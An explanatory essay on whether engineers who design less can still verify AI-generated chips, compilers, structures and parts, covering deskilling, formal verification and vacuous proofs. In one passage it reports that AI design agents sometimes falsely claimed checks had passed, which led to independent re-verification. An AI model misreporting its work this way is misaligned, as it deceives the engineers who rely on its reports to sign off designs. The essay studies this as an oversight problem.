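# Keeping human engineers competent enough to verify AI-generated designs

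## What does it take to check an AI-generated design?

Engineering design means deciding what a chip, program, building or gearbox will be, in enough detail for someone to make it. Before anyone does, someone other than the designer usually checks the drawings and calculations for mistakes and takes responsibility for the result. These checkers have mostly been designers themselves, and they learned to recognise mistakes largely by making them. AI systems now generate designs that engineers used to produce, but firms and regulators still expect engineers to check them. Engineers who design less may not be able to keep checking well.

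### Four designs and their errors

A chip layout is a set of flat shapes, stacked in layers, from which a factory makes a circuit's transistors and wires. A typical error is running two wires so close together that the signal in one disturbs the other. Two standard automated checks test whether the factory can make the shapes and whether they match the circuit diagram, but a layout with this error can pass both. To find the error, the checker computes the stray electrical effects of the wiring and simulates the circuit again with those effects included. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had general-purpose AI agents take several analog circuits from a written specification to a finished layout, and this kind of interference was the main shared fault. One unsupervised agent laid out an analog-to-digital converter in 28.6 minutes, but the converter missed its performance target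 when simulated with the wiring effects included. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) describes compliance with manufacturing rules as the minimum gate, and a layout that complies may still be poor.

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Its worst error is miscompilation, which *GapForge* (2026) defines as the silent generation of incorrect code. The compiled program runs but does the wrong thing. A checker can expose a miscompilation by compiling the same program with two compilers, or with two settings of one compiler, and looking for a difference in behaviour. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, tested a C compiler that AI agents had written from scratch in about five days, using the established compiler Clang as the reference. Of 100 randomly generated programs, 61 passed at first, 29 failed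 to compile, six were miscompiled, and four ran out of time under both compilers. The 29 failures were obvious, but finding the six miscompilations required the comparison with Clang. The agents then repaired all six.

The design of a building's frame covers its beams, columns and joints, and includes the calculations that show it will stand. Suppose the computer model treats the ends of a beam as rigidly fixed, while the joint on the drawing lets them turn. For a load *w* per metre and a span *L*, the model gives a bending moment at mid-span of *wL*²/24, but the real beam has to carry *wL*²/8, three times as much. The analysis runs without an error because both kinds of beam are valid. An engineer can catch the mistake with one line of arithmetic, but only if the beam looks slender enough to make them check. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes an AI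 system that did related structural work, designing a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. The system tested each proposal against physical simulation and against limit states, the conditions that a design code forbids a structure to reach. The China Classification Society gave the design approval in principle.

The design of a machine part, such as a bracket that holds a motor, specifies a shape, a material and a set of tolerances. It may contain an error such as a tight inner corner, where stress concentrates and a crack eventually starts. Engineers compute these stresses with finite element analysis, which divides the part into many small pieces. If the pieces near the corner are too large, the calculation underestimates the peak stress. The checker therefore reruns the analysis with smaller pieces there. If the peak stress rises sharply, the first figure is unreliable.

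These checks require different amounts of knowledge. Running a program through two compilers takes little beyond a second compiler and some time. Suspecting that the beam is the wrong size takes a sense of what a beam of that span should look like, and most people who have that sense developed it by sizing beams.

### Terms

A *specification* states what a design must do. *Verification* checks that the design meets its specification, and *validation* checks that the specification describes what is needed. Suppose the owner of an office building plans to fill a floor with archive shelving but tells nobody. The floor can satisfy every load in its specification and still be wrong for its intended use, and verification will not reveal the problem. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that as AI makes implementation easier, human effort shifts to understanding the problem, specifying behaviour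 and validating the results.

The two kinds of checking are less distinct than their definitions suggest. One of Yoshioka's circuits, a clock generator, had a limit on jitter, the small irregularities in its timing. The simulator could not compute jitter directly from device noise, so the specification had to prescribe a way to estimate it. Anyone verifying that circuit has to judge the assumptions behind the estimate as well as the number.

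In *sign-off*, a responsible person or process formally accepts a design as fit to build. For a chip, this happens before tape-out, when the finished design is sent to be manufactured. Errors are very expensive to fix after that. Yoshioka's agents reached sign-off in the sense that their layouts passed a stated list of checks, which did not include simulating random mismatch between devices. A person who signs off on a real chip has to notice what such a list omits. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that automation concentrates accountability on the engineers, who still have the final say over how a system behaves.

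*Deskilling* is losing a skill through disuse. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, traces concern about it to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work people normally learn it from. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to medical training, but both problems can occur in other fields. A structural engineer of fifty who has stopped sizing beams risks deskilling, while a graduate who has never sized one risks never-skilling. Never-skilling is harder to spot because there is no earlier, better performance to compare with the present one.

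### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers of automatic systems may see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet still leave him the tasks they could not think how to automate. Those tasks include taking over when something has gone wrong, which is when the plant behaves oddly and the operator needs more skill than usual. Automation also removes the practice that would have prepared him to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback.

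Bainbridge also anticipated never-skilling, though she had no word for it. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Where a firm had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, she called the monitor's task impossible, since it would be unclear which to believe when the two disagreed.

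Only some of this applies to design. Much of Bainbridge's case depends on time pressure, because the operator has minutes or seconds and no time to build up a picture of the plant. An engineer checking a layout can rerun the simulation, take a day to think and ask a colleague, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Her claim about knowledge does apply to design. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) restate it for AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that reliable oversight needs the cognitive capacities that extended use of AI degrades.

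### The worry as an argument

Applied to engineering, the worry has four premises:

1. Checking a design draws on the skill of designing.
2. People acquire and keep that skill only by practising it.
3. AI removes the practice.
4. Nothing else replaces the check that engineers then perform less well.

If all four claims are true, engineers will miss some flaws they would once have caught. But each claim is empirical, and a critic can deny any of them.

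Only some ways of checking a design seem to require design skill. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how AI agents located faults in a compiler they were writing. A test program compiled most of the Linux kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and the remaining files with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay somewhere in those remaining files. Someone who had never designed a compiler could follow that procedure, but it works only where a trusted reference already exists. Carlini also warns that people easily see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports a later review of the same compiler's code by Chris Lattner, who is known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang. It is hard to see how anyone without a similar background could have written that review.

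The idea that skill needs practice looks like the safest of the four, but the history of tools gives some reason to doubt it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper adds that generative AI might differ, because calculators took over the calculation but left students to form the thought themselves. It treats the question as open.

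Employers have partial control over whether AI takes away engineers' practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat the ability to check as a stock that declines unless practice or training replenishes it, and they note that simulations or designed exercises might replace routine work. Directing an AI's analyses might also provide some practice. *DUCTILE* (2026), which tested AI agents for engineering analysis with two engineers, leaves open whether such support will enrich engineers' work or exhaust them, and raises the possibility of a "hollow supervision role".

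The remaining premise fails wherever something else catches the flaw, such as an automated check, a second firm or a test on a physical prototype. Yoshioka found that design agents sometimes falsely reported that checks had passed, and so had an independent verifier rerun the checks and recompute the main results from the raw simulation output. The premise can also fail for only some flaws. If a tool catches every spacing error but no misconceived specifications, the premise fails only for spacing errors.

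The argument can also fail, less obviously, if "skill" changes meaning partway through. If engineers who don't practice lose only fluency, such as the speed with which they can draw a layout, but checking requires the ability to see that a number is implausible, then the premises could all be true in some sense and the conclusion would not follow.

### Counting escaped faults

Even a sound version of the argument shows only that engineers will miss a larger share of the flaws in front of them. It does not show that more flaws will reach the world, because AI may also make fewer. An *escaped fault* is a design error that passes every check and reaches the built product, and the expected number of them is a product of three factors:

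escaped faults = number of parts × share that are flawed × share of flaws missed

In an invented example, a firm designs 1,000 circuit blocks, each with at most one flaw. When engineers design the blocks, 20 are flawed and the checkers catch 90 percent of those, so they miss 2. When AI designs them, only 10 are flawed, but the checkers are out of practice and catch 70 percent, so they miss 3.

| 1,000 blocks | Flawed | Share caught | Escaped |
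|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers design | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| AI designs, checkers out of practice | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| AI designs, break-even | 10 | 80% | 2 |

The AI in this example produces half as many flawed blocks as the engineers did, but the firm still ends up worse off because its checking has weakened. With half as many flawed blocks, the firm can miss up to 20 percent of them, rather than 10, without letting more through than before, so it has to catch at least 80 percent. If the AI had produced only 2 flawed blocks, the firm could have stopped checking and been no worse off than before. A better designer can therefore offset weaker checking, but how much weaker the checking can get depends on how much better the designer is. The required catch rate also rises if cheap design leads the firm to build more. With 1,500 blocks and the same rate of flaws, 15 are flawed, and the firm has to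 catch about 87 percent of them to keep the number missed at 2.

A catch rate can fall without any loss of skill if the remaining flaws are harder to spot. Suppose that 10 of the original 20 flaws were easy and 10 were hard, and that checkers caught all the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones, or 90 percent overall. If the AI now avoids the easy mistakes but still makes the hard ones, equally skilled checkers catch 8 of 10, or 80 percent, and 2 flaws escape, as before. In the invented firm, then, the change in the mix of flaws could account for half of the fall from 90 to 70 percent, and only the other half would need deskilling to explain it.

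The share of errors missed also depends on whether the automated checker is working and how much practice people have had. Gan and Gan simulate organisations in which people and an automated checker examine work together, and each organisation decides how much human practice to pay for. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the strongest, the organisation keeps no routine practice, and detection falls from 99.3 percent to 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. If 10 blocks are flawed, the organisation with the strongest checker misses about 0.1 of them on average while the checker works, compared with 1.3 for the one with the weakest, but nearly 8 at the start of an outage, compared with 2.5. The model's parameters were chosen, so the direction of these differences matters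 more than their size. Over a long run of working and broken periods, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent against 15.0, so a firm that tracked only its average would see no reason to keep its people in practice.

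## How much design work does AI do now?

How much practice engineers lose depends on which steps they hand over to AI, and as of late 2026 those steps vary widely between fields. At some software companies, AI writes nearly all the code. In commercial chip design, AI does particular steps under engineers' direction, although research systems have designed small processors from start to finish. Published work on structures and machine parts consists mostly of demonstrations.

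### From specification to tape-out

A chip starts as a specification. Architects decide what the chip's large blocks will be and how data will move between them. Engineers then write RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the logic does at each tick of the clock, and other engineers simulate that code to see whether it meets the specification. A synthesis program converts the RTL into a network of standard logic cells. Other programs place the cells and route the wires, and engineers adjust the layout until every signal arrives on time. The design then goes through final checks (sign-off) and is sent for manufacturing (tape-out).

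Conventional software took over much of the later work in chip design decades ago, such as placing hundreds of thousands of cells, so AI agents are taking on work that had stayed with people, such as writing RTL, operating the tools and verifying the logic. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design, reports that verification takes up more than 60 percent of the design cycle. At the time of the survey, no agent built on a language model had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human involvement.

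### Jalapeño

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, built to run language models rather than train them. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes that no advanced high-performance chip made for a specific purpose has been developed faster. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, instead count from the first hiring for the team and get about 16 months to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast.

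OpenAI also had experienced help. It did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Its partner Broadcom supplied networking technology and handled the silicon implementation, which turns a logical design into something a factory can make. A third company, Celestica, worked on the boards and racks.

In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits its models with exploring possible implementations, shortening the time between changing the design and verifying it, and optimising the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fit on the chip. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog analysis of an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, stresses that the model started from components that engineers had already optimised. The model searched for better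 versions of those components, reduced the area considerably and saved some weeks.

Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes a multi-year schedule as normal for custom AI chips, and the weeks saved are a small part of the difference between that and nine months. But Brockman's figure covers only those optimisations, and AI may have saved more time elsewhere. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, has described engineers running hundreds of agents on verification, timing and area.

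People still seem to make the large design decisions. In OpenAI's announcement, Ho said the team had worked closely with the company's researchers to optimise the architecture for the calculations, memory movement and network traffic that matter most for its models. Choosing that architecture means deciding what the chip is for and which workloads it may handle less well. An agent that reduces the area of a multiplier works within those choices.

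Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes Brockman as saying that none of the AI's optimisations were beyond human designers. Experts responded to the results with "Yeah, this was on my list", but the list held some twenty items that would have taken them another month to reach. These engineers could judge the AI's work well because they had been about to do it themselves. A later team that has always left such optimisations to AI may have no list to compare them with. That team could still simulate the circuit, or use formal tools to prove that the circuit computes the same function as before, but it would lack the independent check of its own design ideas.

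### Small processors designed without engineers

ChipOmni, a system of cooperating AI agents, went further through the design process than OpenAI reports for its own chip, though on a far smaller design. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ChipOmni*, gave it a written specification for a processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, and nobody intervened after the start. ChipOmni first built a minimal processor, then a more capable one with a five-stage pipeline, and finally a small system with memory, a timer and connections to other devices. Over an initial session and 15 more, the agents resolved 12 recorded problems, including syntax errors in the start-up memory and repeated mismatches in an input/output block. The first attempt at detailed wiring broke the manufacturing rules in 82,385 places. Seven rounds of rerouting removed all the violations, and the layout passed physical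 sign-off.

ChipOmni's finished layout has 224,181 logic cells on 5.42 square millimetres. That is less than one percent of the area of Jalapeño, which is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, or roughly 800 square millimetres. The timing target was also undemanding. A 25-megahertz clock allows 40 nanoseconds per cycle, and the slowest path had almost 24 nanoseconds to spare. Much of the difficulty of a commercial layout is making signals arrive on time with hardly any slack, which this design did not test.

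Physical sign-off does not establish that the processor does what the specification asks, and ChipOmni checked that partly with tests it had written itself. If an agent misreads the specification, it can build the same mistake into both the processor and the test, and the test will not catch it. ChipOmni's record at writing checks gives some reason for caution. Wang and colleagues had it write formal assertions (statements about a circuit that a tool can try to prove) for 83 existing designs. The assertions exposed 18.3 percent of deliberately inserted faults, compared with 10.2 percent when the underlying language model worked without ChipOmni. Nobody has yet manufactured the ChipOmni processor.

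VerCore, an earlier processor designed by an AI agent, was designed to run at a higher clock speed. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that an agent from the startup Verkor.io took VerCore from specification to layout in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz and performed about as well as a low-end Intel processor from 2011. According to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, VerCore's makers still think a production-ready design needs five to ten experts. Their agent could get stuck on debugging that a human engineer would have avoided, and the computing power it needed grew faster than the complexity of the design. In November 2026, OpenAI described similar work in which its models improved existing RISC-V cores and designed one from a specification.

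AI can take over RTL writing from engineers without writing every line itself, because it can write C++ and have a conventional tool generate the RTL. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared agents using this method with agents writing RTL directly. The designs made through C++ ran 2.3 times as fast on average, and three of the direct attempts produced no valid design. In one task, the agent used two short directives to ask for a highly parallel circuit, and the tool produced 43,914 lines of RTL. Working directly, the same agent wrote 378 lines, for a circuit that needed about 15 times as many clock cycles. No engineer is likely to read the faster design's RTL, so people would check the short program and trust the tool to generate the RTL correctly, as programmers do with compilers.

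### Compilers and low-level code

Agents have now written compilers too. The Anthropic agents that used GCC to locate their own faults wrote about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, for around $20,000. Carlini, who ran the experiment in early 2026, put most of the human effort into the tests and the working environment rather than the compiler itself. The compiler built a working Linux kernel for three processor families, compiled large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, and passed 99 percent of a demanding suite of tests written for GCC.

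The compiler still had serious gaps. It could not produce the 16-bit code that a PC needs to begin booting Linux, so it used GCC for that part. Its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler's machine code ran more slowly than GCC's with none. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. These failures reflect the state of the art early in the year, and AI models have improved a good deal since then. The division of labour, in which Carlini's design work had largely become designing checks, may last longer.

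Companies now use AI to write some of the low-level code for AI chips. These chips depend on kernels, short routines that carry out the heaviest calculations. OpenAI found that, for selected parts of one language model on Jalapeño, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those its experts had written. The chipmaker AMD also uses AI agents to help write code for its graphics processors. Brockman's experts could recognise the circuit optimisations as items from their own list, but if a kernel is much faster than anything engineers have managed, they may have to work out why it is correct before they can judge it.

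### Structures and machine parts

Mechanical engineers have used a limited form of automated design for years. In topology optimisation, the engineer specifies the loads, the supports and the space available, and a program removes material wherever it carries little stress. Someone then usually has to turn the result into a part that a workshop can make. Some firms also use neural networks trained on earlier simulations, which estimate stress or airflow in seconds and let engineers try more shapes before running a full analysis. Both methods speed up the search for a shape, but the engineer still decides what the loads are and whether the part will do its job.

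There is much less evidence that AI agents design whole structures in ordinary practice. The AI-designed floating wind-turbine foundation received approval in principle, which a classification society gives early on if it sees no fundamental obstacle to the concept. Detailed design and construction need further approval. The foundation and *DUCTILE*'s two-engineer trial show that AI can do some of the design work, but they provide little evidence of how often firms use it for that.

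The quality of automatic feedback is probably one reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues note that ChipOmni depends on accessible tools and on checks that cover a design's key constraints, and that requirements that are hard to turn into such checks remain untested. Engineers can test a compiler on thousands of programs overnight. Structural software can calculate stresses just as readily, but it will not show that the joints in the model differ from those on the drawing, and engineers can rarely test a building by loading it until something breaks. If structural engineers have so far handed little of their design work to AI, a lack of visible deskilling among them is weak evidence that AI does no harm.

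### More code than people review

Software offers the best measurements of what happens when AI output grows faster than the supply of people to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data include 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before they are merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

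The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. He and colleagues made a more cautious estimate by comparing each developer with coworkers in the same months, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

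| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1× | 2× |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, so the company was accepting or rejecting roughly nine times as many changes without a human reviewer. People still read code, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

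It is hard to tell whether this let more faults through. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after merging, which is some evidence that quality held up. But with three times as many changes, the same rate still means about three times as many reversals, and developers reverse a change only after somebody notices that it is wrong. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on spending on the tools, so other firms may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on their reviewers.

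*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with the 90 percent figure for AI-authored pull requests at He and colleagues' company, because an engineer can steer a change without writing any of it. Steering can mean rejecting an agent's first two designs and explaining what is wrong with them, or typing one sentence and approving the result. An engineer gets far more practice from the first kind of steering, but neither percentage distinguishes between the two.

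## Can machines do the checking instead?

An engineer who types one sentence and approves the result gets little practice, but that matters less if a machine can check the result. The argument that it can starts with how AI agents already work in chip design. Zang and colleagues defend using a probabilistic system in zero-tolerance engineering on the grounds that the language model only makes proposals, and conventional tools determine whether they pass. A bad guess then wastes some computing time but is rejected, provided the agent can't alter the tools or misreport their results.

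Tools also have advantages over people as checkers. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the few cases a reviewer thinks of. Software doesn't get bored by repetitive checks or lose its skill through disuse. And programmers already trust their compilers' output without reading it. But a "pass" establishes quite different things depending on the tool, so these advantages alone don't show that tools can replace the engineers' check, or that firms should fund better tools and stop worrying about practice.

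### What a pass establishes

Simulation runs a model of the design on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows that the design behaved correctly on those inputs. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years to try them all. Engineers therefore test a sample and measure coverage, the share of the design that the sample exercised. High coverage shows that the tests exercised most of the circuit, but it doesn't show that the circuit worked correctly.

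Equivalence checking compares two circuits, typically the RTL and its synthesised network of logic cells. The tool gives both circuits the same inputs and joins each pair of outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which produces a 1 only when the outputs differ. A solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits give the same outputs for every input, including all 2⁶⁴ input pairs for the adder. For circuits with memory, the tool also pairs up their registers and shows that if paired registers hold the same values, they will still match after the next clock tick. An engineer could accept an AI's smaller multiplier on this basis without understanding how it works. But the check only shows that the new circuit matches the original RTL, so if the RTL subtracts where it should add, a new circuit with the same error will pass.

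Property checking needs no second circuit. Someone writes an assertion, such as "two blocks never control the bus at once", and the tool looks for a sequence of inputs that violates it. The tool either finds one or proves that none exists, though on large designs it often searches only a fixed number of clock cycles. The result covers only the behavior that the assertions describe. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) tested AI-written assertions on seven designs with seeded faults. The assertions caught 90 to 100 percent of the faults in six designs, but only 36.8 percent in the seventh, a memory controller. Some of the missed faults changed the controller's timing without any visible effect in the cycles that the tool explored. An engineer has to decide whether such a fault is harmless or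 would have a visible effect later.

Translation validation checks what a compiler did to one particular piece of code. Alive2 does this for LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang uses. It compares a function before and after optimisation and either proves the change legitimate or produces an input that shows the problem. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that the two versions need not be equivalent, because compilers may change a program's meaning in permitted ways. Alive2 therefore checks whether the optimised function does only what the original allowed. For instance, C leaves the result undefined when a signed integer grows too large, so a compiler may replace the test *x* + 1 > *x* with "true".

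*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports 47 new bugs found by running the tool of that name on LLVM's own unit tests. The tool follows loops only up to a set number of passes, so it can miss an error that appears later. AI is already removing some of these limits. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote proofs or counterexamples for 148 compiler transformations, and a proof checker confirmed its verdict on 147. These included 27 with loops, though only loops of a restricted kind.

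Alive2 also showed that LLVM's reference manual was vague about how a common instruction should treat a certain kind of undefined value. The manual could be read in at least five ways, and different parts of the compiler relied on different readings, which led to real miscompilations. No checker could settle which reading was correct, so Lopes and colleagues had to explain the choices to LLVM's developers and help them agree on one.

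In finite element analysis, the usual automated check is a convergence test, which reruns the calculation with the part divided into smaller and smaller pieces. If the peak stress in a bracket comes out at 180 megapascals, then 195 with pieces half the size, then 199 when they are halved again, the increases are shrinking by a factor of about four, so the answer is close to 200. At a perfectly sharp right-angled inner corner, each halving would instead raise the stress by about 37 percent, from 180 to 247 to 338 and so on without limit, because the idealised equations make the stress there infinite. Convergence shows that the computer has solved its equations accurately, but not that the model matches the real structure. If a model fixes the ends of an evenly loaded beam that are actually free to rotate, the calculation still converges, but to a third of the real mid-span moment.

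### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics now offers an extreme case of checking without reading. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no accompanying paper. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean community certified it as correct a day later, before anyone could have read it.

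Machines can check Lean proofs, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Lean breaks a proof into steps that each follow from fixed logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step in the same way, regardless of who found the proof or how. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the kernel may have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers as well. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof, under what *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) calls heavy supervision.

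Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, lists four questions for checking a proof: whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to all four. Machines did nearly all the work on the last three, but experts in Lean and number theory had to confirm that the formal statement matched the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which gave the experts a head start and meant that nobody could have tailored the statement to this proof.

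A formal statement can easily be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The code lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and discover the slip. A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved. If the code had covered only positive numbers below ten, Lean would have accepted a proof of it, and a careless reader might have taken Fermat's theorem as proved.

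The Riemann hypothesis also has an unusually short statement. A recent formal proof of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The specification of a commercial processor is surely closer to those definitions than to the Riemann hypothesis.

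A formal proof may also be about something different from what the accompanying document describes. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. This matters in engineering wherever people work from the written document. If a workshop makes a bracket from a drawing, a proof about a slightly different bracket does not verify the one it makes.

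A result can be certified even if nobody can explain it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page working draft, an attempt to turn the argument into ordinary mathematics. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims but proves none of them outright. Meanwhile, a team at Anthropic had cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines within five days, and six checkers accepted the short version. A firm could likewise own a circuit that has been proven to work but that none of its engineers understands. When the requirements changed, the firm would need AI to design a new circuit and prove that it works, and it would need its engineers to state the new requirements correctly.

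### A proof of nothing

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several blocks may use a shared resource. Suppose its specification includes the property "every request is granted within three cycles". Written out for a tool, this means that for every clock cycle *t*:

if request = 1 in cycle *t*, then grant = 1 in at least one of cycles *t* + 1, *t* + 2 and *t* + 3

Suppose the arbiter's grant wire is stuck at 0. If a request arrives in cycle 5, the property requires a grant in cycle 6, 7 or 8. None comes, so the tool reports a failure.

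But tools also need a description of the inputs to expect, or they report failures that could never happen in use. So a person or an AI adds two assumptions: other blocks send requests only while the link to the arbiter is up, and the link stays down until the arbiter has issued its first grant. Each assumption looks reasonable alone, but together they mean that the broken arbiter never receives a request, because it never issues a grant. The "if" part of the property is then false in every cycle, so the property holds in every cycle. The tool reports a correct proof, but the same proof would hold for an arbiter that did nothing at all.

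Verification engineers call such a result vacuous, and tools can detect the most obvious cases by checking whether the assumptions allow any request. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists over-constrained inputs and mismatched signal names among the causes, and notes that commercial tools report vacuous passes separately. Mathematical proofs can also be vacuous. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a published formula that had passed a review for faithfulness even though its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now has a program replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one, because a proof that still works after that change was probably vacuous.

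These tests would miss a slightly less restrictive assumption, such as that requests arrive only one at a time. The property is no longer vacuous, since requests do occur and the arbiter must answer them, but the proof does not cover two blocks making requests at once, which is the reason for having an arbiter. To notice this, an engineer has to understand the assumption and, harder still, know what traffic the circuit will meet in service and recognize simultaneous requests as the hard case. Somebody who has built an arbiter and seen it fail when two requests collided would probably look for that first. It also helps to ask which broken circuits would pass, or to be suspicious when a proof that ought to take an hour finishes in a second.

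Engineers also have to judge whether a vacuous pass matters. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites reports that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, a property about a feature that is switched off in this version of the chip ought to be vacuous. Ordinary software tests have no equivalent of the automatic vacuity check, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), so a programmer has to notice unaided that a test constrains nothing.

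### Loads, materials and supports

Logic circuits suit proof because manufacturers go to great lengths to make transistors behave like ones and zeros. Floors suit it less well. A computer could check a proof that no beam will yield if the load never exceeds 3 kilonewtons per square metre, the steel's yield strength is at least 355 megapascals and the columns don't sink. But each of those conditions is a claim about a building that may not exist yet.

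Archive shelving that the owner never mentioned might weigh 8 kilonewtons per square metre, and a safety factor of 1.5 on the load would cover only 4.5. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to this floor. The other conditions are no more certain, because the steel tests cover only samples from a batch and the boreholes show the ground in only a few places. Chips depend on similar assumptions below the level of logic, such as assumptions about temperature or random differences between transistors.

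Measurement can replace some of these assumptions, and machines can do much of it. Sensors, for example, can record the strain in a beam for years. But someone has to doubt the assumed load before they will measure it, and a tool that takes the load as given will not flag it. This doesn't show that the doubt has to come from a human. Engineers misjudge loads too, and an AI with the records of ten thousand buildings might come to judge them better. But the AI would also be fallible, and a firm would have to trust it on its track record rather than on a proof.

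### AI as a reviewer

When a design can't be proved correct, a second AI can review it as a colleague would. Early evidence was encouraging. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people who read a model's critiques spotted about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that a model trained to criticise code caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The model also reported some bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

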